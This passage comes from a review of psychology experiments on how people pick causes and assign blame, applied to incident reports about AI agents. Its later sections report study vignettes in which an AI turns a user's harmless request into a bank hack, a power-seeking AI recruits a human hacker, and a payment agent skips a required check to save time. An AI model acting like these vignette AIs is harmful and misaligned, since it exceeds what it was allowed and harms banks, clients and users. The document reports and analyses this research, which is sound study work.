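Agents in a log and the people around them act in order. Reuter and colleagues tested whether order alone affects whom people choose as the cause. In their story, Alice and Zoe work for the same company, whose central computer, unknown to anyone, sends an empty email to a non-existent address whenever two people are logged in at once. Of the 2,022 participants, 1,283 read one of 18 versions and said whether Alice, Zoe, both or neither had caused the email, or that they were not sure.

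When the two people logged in at the same moment and no rule forbade it, 81.5% of participants answered "both". When one logged in half an hour after the other, only 39.5% answered "both", and 43.9%, still less than half, named the later person alone.

A broken rule had a stronger effect. In some versions, company policy allowed only Alice to log in during the morning and only Zoe in the afternoon, so that one of them could always answer the phone. Zoe broke this policy by logging in at nine in the morning. When Alice logged in at the same moment, 80.4% of participants named Zoe alone. When Alice logged in half an hour later, 62.7% still named Zoe alone, 20.6% answered "both" and 14.7% named Alice. So most participants did not choose the person who acted last when only the earlier person had broken a rule.

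Reuter and colleagues describe the policy as having nothing to do with the email. The policy had a different purpose, but if Zoe had obeyed it, two people would not have been logged in that morning. The counterfactual account can therefore explain this result, but not the results about grey shirts on a footpath.

The outcome also affected participants' answers. In one version, the double login deleted emails containing important customer information. When Alice and Zoe logged in together without breaking a rule, 43.2% of participants answered that neither had caused this outcome, compared with 11.1% when the only result was an empty email. People seem reluctant to call someone the cause of a harm that nobody could have foreseen. When Zoe had broken a rule, answers did not differ significantly between the bad and neutral outcomes. Reviewers might similarly name even a minor breach as the cause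 of an accident, but conclude that the accident had no cause worth naming if they cannot find a broken rule.

These results apply to a *temporal chain*, in which one event follows another without depending on it. Alice would have logged in whatever Zoe did. Reuter and colleagues report that earlier researchers found different patterns when the events did depend on each other. People tend to name the first event when each one sets off the next, but they tend to name both actions when one person's action creates the opportunity for another's.

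The invoice case contains both kinds of dependence. The mail agent's forwarding set off the payment, while the employee's permission created an opportunity that the payment agent later used. Reviewers may blame the last agent in a chain when agents act independently, for example when two agents edit the same file and the second edit makes the program crash, but we can't conclude from Alice and Zoe that they will always do so.

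### Naming a cause before the outcome

Reviewers investigate past harm, examine near misses, and assess new systems before anyone uses them. Henne and colleagues tested whether broken norms influence judgements about the cause of something that has not happened yet.

Participants watched short videos in which two balls collide and one rolls towards a goal through a forked tube that a paddle can block. Each video stopped before the ball reached the goal. Beforehand, participants learned either that the balls were not supposed to collide or that the paddle was not supposed to do what it did. They then chose whether the collision, the paddle, the shape of the tube, or some other event "will cause the ball to reach the goal".

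In the first experiment, with 275 participants, the odds that participants selected a factor as the cause were about 3 to 14 times higher when it had broken the norm, depending on the video. In the second, with 359 participants, they were about 6 to 14 times higher. These effects occurred even though neither experiment involved any harm for participants to react to.

The effect was weaker in videos where the paddle moved just before the end, so Henne and colleagues varied the order of events in a third experiment with 365 participants. Breaking the norm multiplied a factor's odds of being chosen by about 2.5, and coming last multiplied them by about 1.8. Reuter and colleagues had found the same two tendencies in a story about people.

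In the fourth experiment, 211 participants learned what usually happened from five videos instead of a stated rule, and they again tended to choose the unusual factor in the sixth. Half saw plain balls that moved by the laws of physics, and the other half saw balls with faces and read that people controlled them. The second group was more likely to think that one ball had hit the other on purpose, but Henne and colleagues found no reliable difference in which cause the two groups chose. With about 50 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

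A reviewer may therefore choose the cause of a near miss in much the same way as the cause of a loss. If an agent fails to check a payment that a person then happens to stop, the reviewer may still single out the skipped check as what would have caused the loss, and give little attention to a permission that broke no rule.

### When a pair is the better answer

In almost all of these experiments, participants answered questions about one factor at a time. Only Reuter and colleagues let participants answer "both", and Konuk and colleagues asked directly about combinations of factors.

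In their first experiment, a player drew one ball from each of three boxes, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of getting a coloured ball. All three balls were coloured, and two would have been enough to win. The 356 participants rated each draw, each pair of draws and the full set as the reason for the win. They generally rated pairs above single draws, and they rated the pair from the 50% and 95% boxes highest. They gave the single draws from the 5% and 95% boxes about the same rating. This suggests that people did not rate a pair by averaging its members, because the 50% draw would then have made an equally good pair with either of the others.

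The correlation model can explain the result if it treats each pair as one event. A player seldom draws a coloured ball from the 5% box, so most wins in the imagined rounds come from the other two boxes together.

In the second experiment, people preferred a combination of draws when it was enough to win. A player drew from four boxes, two with purple balls and two with yellow, and won with two purple balls or two yellow ones. In one round, the player drew all four coloured balls. On a scale from 1 to 9, the 311 participants rated pairs of the same colour 7.02 on average and mixed pairs 4.90. The highest-rated single draws, the rare purple ball and the rare yellow one, scored only about 5.2 to 5.3, and the pair combining them was rated poorly.

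In another round, the player drew both purple balls and one yellow ball. All but 51 participants gave the purple pair the highest possible rating. More than half gave the yellow ball the lowest, and adding it to an explanation lowered that explanation's rating. People evidently like a combination when it makes up one complete route to the outcome, rather than simply preferring the longest list.

Participants explained losses differently. When a player drew no coloured balls at all, one miss of each colour was enough to explain the loss, but participants rated sets of three misses 7.37 on average and pairs 6.25. Konuk and colleagues tentatively suggest that people explain a loss as if every miss had been necessary. An incident in which several safeguards failed resembles such a loss, so reviewers may want to list every failed safeguard, including some that would have made no difference by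 themselves.

Forms that allow only one answer cannot record these preferences. In the story about Alice and Zoe, four out of five participants answered "both" when the two logged in together and broke no rule. If the question had offered only the two names, those participants would have had to pick one arbitrarily, and a count of the answers would have looked like a finding about Alice and Zoe.

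An analyst also cannot recover the missing combinations by adding up single answers. Suppose a company can lose money through either of two routes, each with a common fault and a rare one, and all four faults occur in the same incident. If reviewers judge as these participants did, they will tend to enter one of the rare faults on a form with one box. An analyst who collects many such forms would find that the two rare faults were named most often and might conclude that they belong together, although reviewers would have preferred to name the common and rare faults on one route.

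Participants in the first experiment also rated single draws lower if they had rated the pairs first. A form that first asks which factors worked together might therefore make reviewers less satisfied with a single root cause. Konuk and colleagues had participants rate each explanation separately rather than choose one, so how people fill in an actual form is still untested.

### From short stories to incident reviews

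Inflation and supersession appeared consistently in experiments using stories, pictures and videos, with thousands of participants. But the task in every experiment was much simpler than an incident review. Participants in the study by Morris and colleagues finished in about three minutes and earned 35 cents. A reviewer may spend weeks on one incident, discuss it with colleagues and revise the report after objections. The extra time might weaken a first impression or give the reviewer more chances to find arguments for it.

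The researchers also told participants who had broken which rule, and usually how the factors combined to produce the outcome. In the study of machines and organs, Gill and colleagues excluded a further 2,060 people who had failed a check question or shared an internet address with another participant, so the results come from readers who had understood which part was out of place. The reviewer of the invoice case, however, has to find out whether a policy required the supplier check, whether the payment agent had access to that policy and whether the check would have worked. Two reviewers influenced by the same norms could still choose different causes because they believe different things about the incident.

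Few experiments included more than two or three possible causes, and none included more than four. When there are two causes and one involves a breach, only the other's rating can fall. None of these studies measured how the effect of a breach spreads across the dozens of steps in an execution trace, and the models make different predictions about it.

The format of the evidence may also affect a reviewer's judgment. Gill and colleagues cite experiments on a related task, working out what causes what, in which prescriptive norms affected people's answers when the information came as a story but not as numbers. A reviewer who starts from a colleague's written account of the incident might therefore be more sensitive to broken rules than one who starts from a table of error rates.

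The participants were lay people, mostly recruited through websites for paid tasks. Reuter and colleagues found no significant differences between participants with and without training in philosophy, but such training is a poor substitute for experience in investigating accidents. The evidence about repeated judgements is mixed. Gill and colleagues describe a study in which participants judged whether people had acted intentionally, and broken norms affected their judgements much less in the last story than in the first. But in the game with Joe's two boxes, inflation became slightly stronger as participants went on.

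## Experiments that separate judgements of cause from blame

Participants tend to rate a person who broke a rule as more of a cause of a harm than a person who didn't. Psychologists call this the *norm effect*, and they disagree about whether the ratings measure judgements of cause. In Mark Alicke's *culpable control* account, people want to blame someone and exaggerate that person's causal role to justify the blame. Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann think people often take a question about whether someone caused a harm to be about whether that person is accountable for it, and answer without exaggerating. In the counterfactual account, people answer the question as asked, and the alternatives they imagine to what happened affect their judgement of cause.

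A line in an incident report such as "The employee's permission caused the loss" would mean something different under each account. It could be a distorted claim about causes, an accurate but misleadingly worded claim about accountability, or a real causal judgement that depends on what the reviewer thinks the employee should have done.

### A present and a vial of cocaine

Alicke (1992), in *Culpable Causation*, gave 174 psychology students a story about John, who drives home at 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone and hits another car at a junction. Half read that John was hurrying to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and half that he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine. Something else contributed to the crash: oil on the road, a branch in front of the stop sign, or another driver who ran a stop sign. The students then completed the sentence "The primary cause of this accident was".

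Of the 87 students who read that John was hiding a present, 43 named him as the cause, compared with 69 of the 87 who read that he was hiding cocaine. When the other driver had run a stop sign, a minority named John if he was hiding a present (8 of 29), but a majority did if he was hiding cocaine (17 of 29). Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, later called the process behind such answers *blame validation*, in which people immediately react to an event as good or bad and then review the evidence in a way that favours blame.

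The cocaine may have changed the students' view of John's driving as well as their wish to blame him. Güver and Kneer describe replications by the philosopher Justin Sytsma in which participants also thought that the John with the cocaine was a worse driver, and bad driving is a good reason to call someone the cause of a crash.

Güver and Kneer's own experiments give the culpable control account better support. In one, based on a real criminal case, Lauren launches coloured powder over a festival crowd without knowing it can burn. Mark's cigarette ignites it and people are injured. Some of the 195 participants read that the organisers had banned smoking. Others read that Mark had broken a dress code by coming in only his underwear, or that he had agreed to wear a green cap for a world-record attempt and then left it off. The rest read about no rule.

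Participants gave Mark a higher causal rating than that last group did if he had broken the smoking ban (by 1.01 standard deviations), the dress code (0.63) or the agreement about the cap (0.45). They did not think him significantly more likely to have known about the injuries or wanted them. The counterfactual account explains the effect of the smoking ban, but it has trouble with the cap, because wearing a green one would not have stopped the powder from burning. One could reply that the skater in the grey shirt could have stayed off the footpath, but that kind of reply hardly works for a cap.

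Güver and Kneer then showed another 287 people two versions on the same page, one with no rule and one with a broken rule. Breaking the smoking ban still raised the causal rating, by 0.70 standard deviations, but the effects for the dress code and the cap fell to 0.09 and 0.04, and neither was significant. More than 70% of those who read about the dress code and more than 80% of those who read about the cap gave both versions the same causal rating.

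People therefore seem to reject the influence of an irrelevant rule on their judgement once they notice it, but to accept the influence of a relevant one. Some may just have wanted to look consistent, since the page made the difference between the versions obvious. Reviewers normally see only one version of an incident, but a colleague can supply the other by asking whether they would still choose the payment agent as the cause if it had named its files correctly.

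### Gardeners and fertilisers

Samland and Waldmann (2016), in *How prescriptive norms influence causal inferences*, report five experiments that they think favour their account over the other two. One concerns Tom, who has two gardeners, Alex and Benni, and two fertilisers. Tom has read that using more than one kind can damage plants, so he wants both gardeners to use the first. Alex uses the first and Benni uses the second, and the plants they both look after dry up.

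When asked which gardener caused the damage, people tended to name Benni, who had used the wrong fertiliser, but when asked which of the two chemicals caused it, they showed no such preference for the one Tom did not want. Samland and Waldmann argue that this is because nobody can hold a chemical accountable, so a question about chemicals can only be about causes. Participants' answers about Benni also changed with his accountability, although the fertiliser was the same each time. In some versions he picked up the wrong fertiliser by accident, Tom forgot to give him the instruction, or Alex lied to him about it.

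The two psychologists had already tried to make the question's causal meaning plainer in *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions*. When participants learned how the causes worked from a series of individual trials instead of a story, norms did not influence their causal judgements. If this account is right, a reviewer who names the employee as the cause may mean that the employee should answer for the loss, and may agree completely with a colleague who names the payment agent.

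### The malfunctioning lever

Kominsky and Phillips (2019) replied with four experiments in *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools*. They argue that the counterfactual account can explain the gardeners too, because people can imagine Benni acting differently without imagining the chemical behaving differently. In the first experiment, participants' views about which alternatives were relevant closely matched their causal judgements. In the second, the relation between the two depended on the causal structure, as only counterfactual accounts predict. In the third, making particular alternatives more relevant had similar effects on ratings of people and artefacts. In the fourth, a malfunction affected causal judgements of an artefact much as immoral conduct affects judgements of a person.

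Phillips and Kominsky (2017) describe three earlier experiments along the same lines in *Causation and norms of proper functioning*. In the first, 439 people read the story about the gardeners. Before judging the cause, they said whether it was relevant to consider what each gardener, or each chemical, could have done differently. Their answers correlated with their later causal judgements at 0.65 for the gardeners and 0.28 for the chemicals. These correlations don't show which judgement influenced the other, and a wish to blame Benni could have produced both.

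The second experiment used a story about a vending machine in a university department. Professor Smith pulls the red lever, an assistant pulls the black one, and later a student who needs a pencil for a test cannot get one. In one version, professors are not allowed to take pencils, and Smith knows this. In another, Smith only wants an eraser, but the red lever malfunctions and drops a broken pencil as well. The 258 participants included in the analysis were asked either which person or which lever had caused the problem.

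When Smith had broken the rule, participants tended to name Smith over the assistant but did not favour the red lever over the black. When the lever had malfunctioned, they favoured the red lever but not Smith. The malfunction was neither rare nor immoral, so the lever's failure to work as it should must have made the difference. A defender of Samland and Waldmann could reply that English speakers also call a faulty valve "responsible" for a leak, but this sense of the word is much weaker than the one in which Benni is accountable to Tom.

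In the third experiment, nobody broke a rule and both levers worked. Some of the 423 participants first described how Smith might not have taken a pencil. Others described how the red lever might not have produced one, and the rest just described the story. All then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that Smith and the lever had caused the problem.

| What participants described first | Agreement that Smith was the cause | Agreement that the lever was the cause |
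|---|---|---|
| How Smith could have acted differently | 33.0 | 10.1 |
| How the lever could have worked differently | 24.4 | 20.1 |
| The story | 18.2 | 8.6 |

Imagining that something had happened differently raised participants' ratings of it as a cause. The average ratings all stayed well below the midpoint of the scale, so the exercise did not persuade participants in general that Smith or the lever was the cause. Still, opening a review meeting with "what could the payment agent have done differently?" may steer the discussion towards the payment agent before anyone has mentioned a policy.

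Blame also doesn't explain a result in *Inference From Explanation*, by Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg. Billy and Suzy share an office with a motion detector. Their boss tells one of them to stay away the next morning, but both come in and the detector goes off. When the detector needed two people to set it off, 87% of participants named the employee who had disobeyed. When one person was enough, only 37% did, and the rest named the employee who had followed the instruction. This second pattern, called abnormal deflation, is the opposite of what a wish to blame would produce.

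The counterfactual account therefore explains more of these results than either rival, including the ones about levers and motion detectors, but it doesn't explain the green cap result. A wish to blame may well have a separate effect when people judge a person quickly and see only one version of events. It is uncertain how much of that effect would survive weeks of professional review.

### Actor or tool

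A reviewer can see an AI agent as an actor, like Professor Smith, or as a tool, like the vending machine's red lever. Suppose company policy requires a supplier check and the payment agent pays without one. A reviewer who sees the agent as an actor will think it disobeyed a rule, while one who sees it as a tool that should run the check will think it malfunctioned. Both reviewers should rate the agent as more of a cause.

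The result changes if the agent never had a checking function and the employee used the agent anyway. In that case the employee broke the policy, and the agent resembles Benni's fertiliser. If reviewers judge as Samland and Waldmann's participants did, they will rate the employee as more of a cause but will not raise their rating of the agent. The payment log could be identical in all these cases, showing that an invoice arrived, no check ran and the money was sent.

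People may judge cause differently depending on whether they see an actor or an object, even when the event is the same. González, Gerstenberg and Phillips (2023) showed two groups the same physical simulation, with an animate agent for one group and an inanimate object for the other. Participants rated the agent as more of a cause and thought that the outcome depended on it more. Henne and colleagues found no reliable difference when they put faces on the balls in their videos, though they asked participants to choose a cause rather than rate one. In Carro and Lagnado's baseline scenario, an AI uses illegal means to reach a person's innocuous goal. Participants rated the AI above the person on both cause and blame.

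Reviewers also have to decide what counts as part of the agent. The payment agent consists of a language model, written instructions and software that sends the money. Phillips and Kominsky note that psychologists have hardly studied which aspects of an event people treat as separate. A reviewer who treats the three parts as one will probably write that the agent skipped the check. Another might separate them and write that the instructions never mentioned a check, which points to whoever wrote them.

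### What the actor knew

Samland and Waldmann took Benni's excuses as a sign that people were judging accountability. In *Causation by Ignorance*, Kirfel and Lagnado (2021) suggest that knowledge also matters because it changes which alternatives people imagine.

In the first experiment, 121 participants read two versions of a story, such as one about a doctor who gives a patient a new drug that causes leg cramps. They rated how far the doctor had caused the cramps on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.22 when the doctor knew about the side effect and 3.96 when the doctor didn't. Participants also completed a sentence about how the patient could have avoided the cramps. They mostly imagined a different action, such as not giving the drug, when the doctor knew about the side effect, but were more likely to imagine the doctor knowing about it when the doctor didn't.

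In both versions of the second experiment, the doctor did not know about the side effect. An email about it had arrived, but either the doctor saw it and did not read it, or the mail system wrongly marked it as spam and deleted it. The 150 participants gave the doctor an average causal rating of 5.73 when the email was unread and 3.52 when it was deleted. In the unread version, they usually imagined the doctor reading the email. In the deleted version, they more often imagined a change that did not depend on the doctor, such as a working mail system.

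When the mail system was at fault, participants also rated the doctor as less blameworthy for not knowing (2.75, compared with 6.09). The experiment therefore fits both the counterfactual account and the accounts based on blame or accountability.

Other studies suggest that what a person knew affects judgements of whether they caused an outcome quite generally. In *I know what you did last summer (and how often)*, Kirfel and Lagnado argue that even the effect of unusual behaviour on ratings of people comes from changing what those people seem to have known. In *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance*, Kirfel and Phillips (2022) replicated and extended twelve earlier studies of norms in two large experiments. Güver and Kneer cite this paper for the finding that people who unknowingly break a norm do not seem more of a cause than people who keep it.

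For an AI agent, reviewers can often answer part of this question from a log. The log may show that the text the payment agent received included the supplier policy, that the agent had a link to the policy and did not open it, or that another program cut the policy out to save space. If reviewers treat agents like the doctor, they will judge the agent to be more of a cause when it left the link unopened, and will look at the other program when that program cut the policy. However, a policy in the text may have had no effect on what the agent did, so its presence is weaker evidence of knowledge than a doctor's having read an email.

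### The case for naming one cause

Even if norms shape causal judgements, people may be right to let them. Alicke describes three reasons for picking out a cause, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg named after a lantern, a handle and a stain. People may pick the cause that explains why things went differently this time (the lantern), the one that lets people control the outcome (the handle), or the one that shows who was at fault (the stain). Culpable control concerns the stain, whereas the usual defence of selecting one cause relies on the handle.

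Kirfel and colleagues make this defence precise. They take the most useful factor to be the one with the largest value of:

chance of the outcome if someone brings the factor about − chance of the outcome if someone prevents it

In one example, ball A gets past a barrier 20% of the time and ball B 80% of the time. If both must get through to move a third ball, A getting through raises the probability that the third ball moves by 0.8, and B getting through raises it by 0.2. If either is enough, the increases are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The better factor to act on is therefore the rarer one, A, when both are needed, and the more common one, B, when either is enough. People also tend to name these factors as the cause.

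This calculation suits someone who wants the outcome to happen, but a company that wants to prevent a loss should compare its present risk with the risk after a repair. With the invented probabilities used earlier, the probability that all four factors in the invoice case occur together is 0.00855. Eliminating any one factor reduces that to zero, and halving the probability of any one halves it. The company therefore has no reason based on these probabilities to repair the rule-breaking factor rather than an ordinary one, and should choose by cost and by what it can control. A broken rule may still be a good place to start, since enforcing a rule that staff already accept can be cheap.

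The defence is stronger in disjunctive cases. If one payment agent approves 20% of false bills, a second approves 80%, and either can release the money, 84% of false bills get paid. Removing the first agent reduces this to 80%, while removing the second reduces it to 20%.

Naming one cause can also convey a lot in a few words. In an example from Kirfel and colleagues, Suzy must pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. She knows one subject well and the other badly. When she says "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!", her flatmate can guess that anatomy was her weak subject.

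Kirfel and colleagues tested such guesses by telling participants which of two causes an imaginary person, Ben, had named. In the first experiment, 154 people knew how the causes combined and had to infer whether the named one was abnormal. On a scale where 100 meant definitely abnormal, they averaged 85 when both causes were necessary and 41 when either alone was enough. In the second, 143 people knew which cause was abnormal and had to infer how the causes combined. On a scale where 100 meant that both causes were definitely necessary, they averaged 74 when Ben had named the abnormal cause and 27 when he had named the normal one.

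Bayes' rule gives almost the same figure. When participants chose a cause themselves, they named the abnormal one 87% of the time if both causes were necessary and 33% of the time if one was enough. If the two structures are equally likely initially and Ben names the abnormal cause, the probability that both causes were necessary is 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33), or about 0.73.

These listeners already knew half of the answer, but someone outside the company who reads "Root cause: employee granted excessive permissions" may know neither what is normal there nor how the factors combined. To this reader, the line could mean that an unusual permission did harm only in combination with other factors, or that a routine permission was enough by itself. Kirfel and colleagues reply that the reader may not need to know which is true, because the named factor is the one to change either way.

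That reply assumes that the writer chose the cause with prevention in mind and that the reader can act on it. An engineer at the payment agent's vendor cannot change the customer's permissions and would learn more from a line about the missing check. Hart and Honoré make the same point with an example that Alicke repeats, in which a man with stomach ulcers gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife may say that the parsnips caused it, while his doctor may name the ulcers. Both answers are useful to the people who give them, but a stranger who hears only the wife's might conclude that parsnips give everyone indigestion.

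Readers also have to guess how the writer chooses which cause to name. In the second experiment, only 80 of the 143 participants named the abnormal cause when both causes were necessary and the normal cause when one was enough. Another 44 named the abnormal cause both times, so a listener would not be able to tell from their choice whether both causes were necessary.

### Three tests for bias

Naming one cause can therefore be useful shorthand or a mistake. The three tests below are proposed ways for a reviewer to tell which. They are based on these experiments, but none of the studies contains them.

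A reviewer's choice of cause is biased if it changes when only an irrelevant detail changes. A detail is irrelevant here if it affects neither what would have happened under any alternative nor what anyone knew or could do. The company should decide beforehand which details are irrelevant, because some only look that way. John's cocaine, for example, may suggest something relevant about him as a driver. To test for bias, the company could give reviewers the same log but add a breach of a file-naming rule to half the copies. It would need many reviewers, because people differ even when they read the same version. Güver and Kneer had about fifty people for each version of the festival story. Showing each reviewer both versions would take fewer people, but it might remove the bias the company wants to measure.

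A selection is also biased if it leads the reviewer to drop a factor whose removal would prevent a recurrence. To check this, someone other than the reviewer can list the contributing causes, mark those the company could realistically change, and look for each marked cause in the findings and planned repairs. A report can name the fraud as the cause and still pass if it also requires a supplier check that the payment agent cannot skip. It fails if naming the fraud led everyone to overlook the check. The bank's processing of the transfer does not belong on the list because the company cannot do business without it.

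The last test is whether the named cause misleads readers about the mechanism. People who have not seen the log can read the report and then answer questions such as whether a narrower permission would have stopped the payment, whether a supplier check would have stopped it even with the broad permission, and whether the employee did anything that colleagues did not. If their answers differ from what the investigators found, the choice of cause has misled them, even if every sentence in the report is true. The line about excessive permissions could probably pass if another sentence explained that all four factors were necessary and that most employees had granted the same permission.

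## Experiments in which an AI system shares the harm

Most of the experiments so far were about people, coloured balls and machines too simple to choose how to reach a goal. Carro and Lagnado ran five studies about an AI system that could make that choice. They recruited British and American adults through Prolific, a website for paid research. Each participant read one version of a story in which an AI hacks a bank. Participants then used separate 0–100 scales to rate each party's causality, blame and foreseeability, and how likely the losses would have been without that party.

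### A request to make money quickly

In the first study, 50 people read that an AI with millions of users had hacked hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, costing the bank and its clients millions of dollars. A user, Henry Brown, had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" without mentioning a bank or a crime. The AI considered various options and chose on its own to hack the accounts.

Participants gave the AI an average causality rating of 80.4 and Henry 42.2. They also rated the AI higher for blame (78.4 against 45) and foreseeability (67.9 against 38.1). They thought the losses would have been less likely without the AI (16.1) than without Henry (38.3). In the story, Henry's request triggered the hack, so under a strict but-for test both likelihood ratings would be close to zero. Some participants may have reasoned that another of the AI's users would eventually have made a similar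 request.

The second study compared three versions of the story, and in all of them Henry wanted money for a political campaign. In one, Henry told the AI to get the money by hacking the bank. Another repeated the first study's story, in which Henry made a harmless request and the AI chose the crime. In the last, Henry only told the AI about his political ambitions, and the AI began to seek power and decided on its own to raise money and to hack.

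When Henry ordered the hack, his causality rating was 82 and the AI's was 62.2. When he made the harmless request, the AI's rating was 79.5 and his was 50.9. In the third version Henry asked for nothing, yet the ratings were almost the same as in the second, at 78.1 for the AI and 48 for Henry.

Participants who read that Henry ordered the hack saw him and the AI as about equally necessary for the losses, which they rated 24 for likelihood without Henry and 22 without the AI, a difference that was not significant. Yet they rated Henry's causality 20 points higher. People evidently select among necessary causes when one of them is an AI, as they do when all the causes are people. If reviewers do the same, the wording of an instruction could determine what they name as the cause. They would name an employee who tells a payment agent to skip the supplier check, but they would name the agent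 if the employee only asks for the backlog to be cleared by Friday and the agent skips the check to save time.

Some of the reported sample sizes are inconsistent. Carro and Lagnado recruited 159 people for the second study but report final groups of 54, 56 and 52, which total 162. They recruited 160 for the third study, but some of its statistical tests imply 168. A few averages also differ by a point or two between the main text and the appendix. Errors this small would not reverse a gap of 20 or 30 points, but they are a reason for caution about results that barely reached significance.

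### Nearness, crime and intention

In the first study, the AI was closest to the harm, was the only party that broke the law, and was the only one that meant to hack anything. Any of these could explain its high rating. When participants explained their answers, 26% of the responses mentioned intention or foreseeability, 20% mentioned autonomy, and 18% mentioned a broken norm. These explanations are weak evidence, because people do not always know what influenced them.

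The second study shows that nearness was not decisive. The AI carried out the hack in every version, but Henry still scored higher when he had ordered it. The study does not separate the other influences, because several things changed together. When Henry gave the order, he also broke the law, intended the crime and left the AI less to decide. Only this version calls him "a malicious user".

In an earlier experiment with two people, participants mostly judged the person who carried out an order to be the cause, whereas here they chose the one who gave it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that autonomy could explain the difference, since a person can refuse an order, while an AI seems to be under its user's control.

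Supersession could also explain part of the result. Henry's harmless request became a crime, and people tend to see one party as less of a cause when the other breaks a norm. If so, the AI's rating, which fell from 79.5 to 62.2, would have fallen even if participants had thought the AI was completely free to refuse.

### The same act by a person and by an AI

The third study swapped the roles. In one version, a "rogue" AI ordered Henry to hack the bank, and he did. In the other, the AI only told Henry to "generate money quickly", and Henry thought of the hacking himself. In both, the AI wanted money for its own political campaign. The table compares causality ratings for the same role in the second and third studies.

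| Role in the story | When a person had it | When the AI had it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hack | 82.0 | 56.3 |
| Carries out the hack as ordered | 84.4 | 62.2 |
| Sets a harmless goal | 50.9 | 27.4 |
| Chooses to hack to reach that goal | 92.7 | 79.5 |

The person scored higher in every row, by 13 to 26 points. So the first study does not show that people see an AI as more of a cause than a person who acts the same way. The AI scored higher than Henry because of what each of them did, and a person who did what the AI did would have scored even higher.

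These figures also allow a rough check on supersession. When the instruction changed from a harmless goal to an order to hack, the rating fell by about 8 points for a person who did the hacking and by about 17 for an AI. If supersession were the whole explanation and affected both equally, the two falls should be similar. The larger fall for the AI fits the idea that people see an order as a better excuse for an AI than for a person.

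That reading is tentative. The difference between the two falls comes from four separate groups of participants, and Carro and Lagnado did not test it. The person's ratings were also so close to the top of the scale that they had little room to vary. Some participants may have given the AI low ratings because they did not believe a story in which an AI with political ambitions recruits a human hacker.

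### A careless developer

The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Henry ordered the hack, the developer had learned in testing that the AI could identify banking infrastructure and suggest ways to attack it, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version with the harmless request, the developer had not done enough security testing. Henry had also left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to watch it continuously.

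The fifth study left out the developer and instead divided the AI into two parts. The table lists the causality ratings from these studies alongside those for the simpler stories in the second study.

| Parties in the story | User ordered the hack | User set a harmless goal |
|---|---|---|
| User and AI | User 82.0, AI 62.2 | User 50.9, AI 79.5 |
| User, AI and developer | User 85.7, AI 54.3, developer 77.9 | User 38.1, AI 73.3, developer 81.8 |
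| User, language model and acting tool | User 88.7, model 51.8, tool 56.7 | User 25.0, model 68.7, tool 78.4 |

The developer's causality rating was close to that of whichever party had chosen the crime. In the harmless-goal version, participants blamed the developer more than the AI (82.2 against 68.5), though the developer had not wanted the hack and had acted long before it. But the developer behaved badly in both versions. Without a third version about a careful developer, we can't tell whether people consider any company that builds an AI a cause of what the AI does, or only a careless one. In the invoice case, a vendor that had tested its payment agent thoroughly might get a much lower causality rating.

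Carro and Lagnado report that adding the developer lowered the rating of the user with the harmless goal from 50.9 to 38.1 but did not significantly change the AI's rating. They conclude that adding a human to the story affects only how people judge the other humans. However, the two stories also differed in other ways, since only the earlier one mentioned Henry's political campaign and only the later one mentioned the shopping trip.

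The first study also left out the campaign, and Henry scored 42.2 there. The fall from that figure is only about 4 points. The shopping trip complicates this comparison too. Leaving the AI unsupervised should have made Henry seem more of a cause, which may have hidden part of the developer's effect. The size of that effect is therefore uncertain.

When Henry ordered the hack, participants put the likelihood that the losses would have happened without him at 58.8 if the story included the developer and 24 if it didn't. With the developer included, then, participants on average thought the losses would probably have happened anyway, yet they still gave Henry the highest causality rating of the three parties. Perhaps they assumed that somebody else would have misused an AI that its developer knew to be dangerous. Henry's case would then resemble that of the assassin whose colleague was waiting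 to poison the same drink.

### One AI or two parts

In the fifth study, the AI consisted of a language model, which interpreted Henry's request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool", which took the login details and transferred the money. About 80 people read each version. When Henry had set a harmless goal, his causality rating was 25.0, compared with 50.9 when he made the same request but the story described the AI as a single system. His blame rating was 28.2, compared with 49.7.

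Part of this fall may come from the missing campaign, since the fifth study's story did not mention it either. If the first study's 42.2 is the better baseline, the split reduced Henry's rating by about 17 points instead of 26, which is still a large effect. The Henry who ordered the hack scored 88.7 with the split, slightly more than before.

The AI's causality rating fell less than Carro and Lagnado suggest. They report a drop from 79.5 to 68.7 after the AI was split into a language model and a tool, but 68.7 is the rating of the language model alone. The tool was rated 78.4, so the average for the two parts is about 73.5.

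Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they didn't have to lower Henry's rating when the number of parties grew. Carro and Lagnado think that people nevertheless spread responsibility over all the parties they can see. The split story also explains the AI's workings in more detail, which makes Henry's request a smaller part of the story. To find out whether the extra parties or the extra detail matters, an experiment would have to add detail without adding parties.

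The result matters for incidents with several agents because the report's writer decides how many agents to list. The invoice report could refer to "the AI system" or list the mail agent, the payment agent, the language model behind them and the software that sends the money separately. If readers judge as these participants did, the longer list will make an employee who gave an ordinary permission seem less of a cause, but not an employee who knowingly helped the fraudster. Reviewers could check for this effect by giving some readers a version that groups all the agents together. Nobody knows whether ten entries would have a stronger effect than three.

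In the harmless-goal version, participants also rated the acting tool as significantly more of a cause than the language model that had planned the hack. An engineer might well disagree, because in many real agents the part that acts is ordinary software that carries out whatever command the model writes. A lay reader of "the payment module sent the money" could therefore name the module as the cause, even though the decision to pay came from the model.

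### Cars with two drivers

Several years earlier, Awad, Levine and colleagues had studied similar questions with automated cars in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). In their stories, a car kills a pedestrian. A main driver steers while a second driver monitors and can take over, and each can be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver is on a safe course and the second swerves into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the second does nothing.

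In the first of five studies by Awad and colleagues, 786 American participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility on 100-point scales, and the researchers analysed the two ratings together. When only one driver had made a mistake, that driver's rating was about 64 points higher than the other's, and whether the mistaken driver was human or machine made no reliable difference. When both had made a mistake, the human driver's rating was about 17 points higher than the machine's.

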